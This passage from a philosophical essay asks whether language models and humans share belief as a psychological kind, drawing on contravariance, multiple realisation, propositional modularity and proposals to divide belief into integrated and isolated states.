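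This convergence isn't on belief, however. Sripada himself notes that production systems can compute anything that any computer can. The tea-making robot is a production system, and few people would say that it shares the film-goer's type of mental state. A likeness this general is mostly useful as a guide to where to look for more specific ones.

Sripada's other argument borrows from Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins, who call their view contravariance. As a problem gets harder and more general, fewer solutions work, so the systems that solve it should end up more alike. He adds that two systems with similar architectures have even fewer possible solutions. He cites evidence that larger and more capable models tend to match human brain activity better, though he admits the literature is mixed. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) likewise finds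 that predicting language can by itself produce human-like representations of concepts.

However, people and models may not be solving the same problem. *A promise of LLMs* points out that models learn from 30 trillion words, whereas people learn from roughly 100 million. With 300,000 times as much text, models can use solutions that would not help a child, such as learning which phrases usually go together in thousands of specialised subjects.

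Sripada gives smaller figures for the models but still calls the gap "an embarrassment for my position". He replies that two rooms can end up with the same arrangement of furniture by different routes. That is true, and Khalidi would agree that members of a kind can have different histories. But contravariance was supposed to be why we expected humans and models to share an arrangement, and it supports that expectation only if the problems they solve are alike. Without that support, we have to compare the internal arrangements of humans and models directly.

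### Whether belief has more than one realiser

Most philosophers accept that different physical systems could realise one psychological kind, but Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro think they accept it too easily. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), they argue that two things realise a kind in different ways only if their differences contribute to what makes them members of the kind and exceed the ordinary variation among its members. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour don't meet this standard, because colour has nothing to do with removing corks. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with a pair of wings are better candidates.

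Polger and Shapiro think real cases of multiple realisation are much rarer than people suppose. In one well-known experiment, researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from their eyes reached the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The rewired tissue developed much of the structure of normal visual cortex, and the ferrets could see, though less well than usual. This makes the experiment a weaker example of vision realised in a new way than it first appears, because the realisers were less different and the abilities less alike.

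William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale had similarly complained in 1999 that philosophers make multiple realisation look common by describing mental states coarsely and brains finely. If we compare "believing that it will rain" with the exact pattern of connections in a brain, even two people will seem to realise the belief differently.

By Polger and Shapiro's standard, the fact that a model runs on silicon is probably as irrelevant as a corkscrew's colour. A more relevant difference is that a model can look up earlier parts of the conversation almost exactly, while a person relies on patchy memory, which affects how each keeps a belief. But the more a difference affects the role a belief plays, the more likely it is that psychological generalisations will hold for only one of the two. In that case, human and model beliefs would be two kinds of state rather than one kind with two realisers.

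Jaegwon Kim illustrated this problem in 1992 with jade. "Jade" names two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but have different chemical structures. If you measure the density of a thousand pieces of jadeite, you learn nothing about nephrite. Kim thought that if belief had really different realisers, its psychology would likewise break up into a separate science for each. Jerry Fodor replied that we have to find out whether generalisations hold across different realisers, and this is clearly the better approach for models. The list-memory results suggest that some generalisations hold for both humans and models, while the results about reversed facts suggest that others don't.

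Someone who doubts that multiple realisation is common can still think that models believe things, because if the film-goer and the model turned out to have the same mechanism at the relevant level, they would share a kind with no relevant difference in how it is realised. *Aliens, Octopuses, and Robots, Again* is more negative about current models, for a different reason. It argues that a system has cognitive states only if it satisfies a psychological theory as a whole, and that language models "do not yet realize a full psychological theory", however impressive their conversation. This requirement is fair for the claim that a model has a mind like ours. Belief requires at least desire and inference, but it is less clear that it requires the rest of human psychology.

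McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, accept multiple realisation but reject the common conclusion that psychologists can therefore ignore brains and neural networks. They compare belief to chess. You can play with plastic pieces or with coconuts in the sand, so being a pawn doesn't depend on what a piece is made of. Someone who already knows the rules learns nothing from examining the pieces. But if you had to work out the rules by watching, it would help to see that the pieces in the front row all look the same, since that suggests they all move the same way. We are in that position with belief, because we don't already know the rules.

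McGrath and Russin use this point against Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks could at most be "mere" implementations of the symbolic processes that psychologists already studied. Studying a network that implements such a process may still show that the process differs from what psychologists expected. That seems right, but it makes the sameness claim harder to test. Any change to the rules of chess gives you a different game, but psychological terms are looser. When a model departs from the theory, we could say either that we have learned something about belief or that the model has something other than belief. Deciding in advance which generalisations a believer has to satisfy would at least keep us from choosing whichever answer we prefer.

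### Beliefs that act one at a time

So far we have assumed that human belief is a single kind. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon questioned this in "Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" (1990). They said common sense treats beliefs as propositionally modular: each one has a meaning, can come or go more or less by itself, and can cause behaviour while others stay inactive. In their example, Alice has two reasons to go to her office. She wants to send e-mail and believes she can do it there, and she wants to speak to her research assistant and believes he will be there. We think that only one of these beliefs might have made her go, and that there is a fact about whether it was one or both.

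They then trained a tiny neural network, with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output, to judge sixteen sentences like "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have gills" as true or false. The network stored all sixteen judgements in the same set of weights. No particular weights stood for the fact that dogs have fur, so it made little sense to ask whether that fact alone had caused a given answer. When they trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", its weights differed from the first network's throughout.

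"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) argues that countless networks could store the fact that dogs have fur, but their weights would have nothing in common that a scientist could use to generalise. The paper concludes that if human memory works like this, beliefs as common sense describes them do not exist. It is far from clear that human memory does work like this, and critics replied that the weights are the wrong place to look for beliefs. When a network processes "Dogs have fur", its activations may contain a distinct pattern that causes the answer, even though the weights that produced the pattern also store everything else the network has learned.

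Language models seem to fit this reply fairly well, since the Texas and J-space swaps changed particular conclusions by changing active states. But those experiments changed one concept at a time, which is only a step towards changing one proposition at a time. A closer test would copy Alice's situation by giving a model two good reasons for a choice, finding the active state for each, and suppressing them separately. If suppressing the first reversed the choice and suppressing the second didn't, the model would have made the choice for the first reason.

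AlphaEdit's poor results with edits to particular weights suggest that beliefs stored in the weights are less modular. An agent with a memory file has far more modular beliefs, because each memory is a separate sentence that a programmer can delete. *AI Wellbeing* says that such agents satisfy the hypothesis that thought takes place in an inner language, since "their language of thought is English". By this one measure, such an agent may fit the common-sense picture of belief better than a person does. Common sense could then be right about the agent's beliefs and wrong about ours, in which case the two would not be the same kind of state.

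### Dividing belief

If human belief isn't one kind, scientists could drop the concept or divide it. In 1981, Paul Churchland expected a mature neuroscience to replace all talk of beliefs and desires, even in everyday life. Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, discusses a milder proposal by Jenson, under which scientists would replace the category with more precise ones but ordinary people could go on talking about beliefs.

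Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction within memory. In the 1950s and 1960s, they studied a patient known as H.M., who could no longer form lasting memories of events after brain surgery. He improved from day to day at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although he never remembered having done it before. They concluded that remembering an event and acquiring a skill depend on different systems. Psychologists still call both "memory", but they no longer expect every finding about one to hold for the other.

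One proposal divides belief into states that can combine with almost anything else a person thinks and states that remain isolated. The film-goer's belief about Fincher is of the first kind, since it can play a part in any conclusion she draws about films, quizzes or people called David. A stored rule of grammar can be of the second kind. English speakers immediately notice that something is wrong with "the problem were solved", presumably because of such a rule, but many of them couldn't state it or use it in an argument.

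Moore thinks it is too early to replace belief with these two categories. The evidence he reviews suggests that states can be more or less isolated, with no clear boundary between the groups. The states infants use to track what other people think are particularly hard to classify. He also points out that developmental psychologists still rely on the general concept of belief, sometimes under another name, and have made progress with it. If he is right, it still makes sense for now to claim that a model shares human belief as a whole. But even without a sharp boundary, the division helps us say which part of human belief a model might share.

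The active, widely connected part of belief is the best candidate for a kind that humans and models share. A fact in the prompt can support inferences in either direction, and changing an active concept can change what the model says about capitals, languages and continents. Information that a probe can read but that has little effect on the model's conclusions is more like an isolated state. The lasting part of belief is the worst candidate. In people, it gets stronger with repetition, changes permanently after a correction, and usually supports the same inferences later. A model's weights, by contrast, stay fixed between conversations, and GPT-4 could use the facts stored in its weights much more easily in one direction than in the other.

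So when a model and the film-goer each work out what else the director of *Fight Club* has made, they may be in the same kind of state. But the model may have no state of the same kind as the belief she has held since she saw the film in 1999. A memory file would give the model something that lasts, though for now that looks more like Otto's notebook than Inga's memory.
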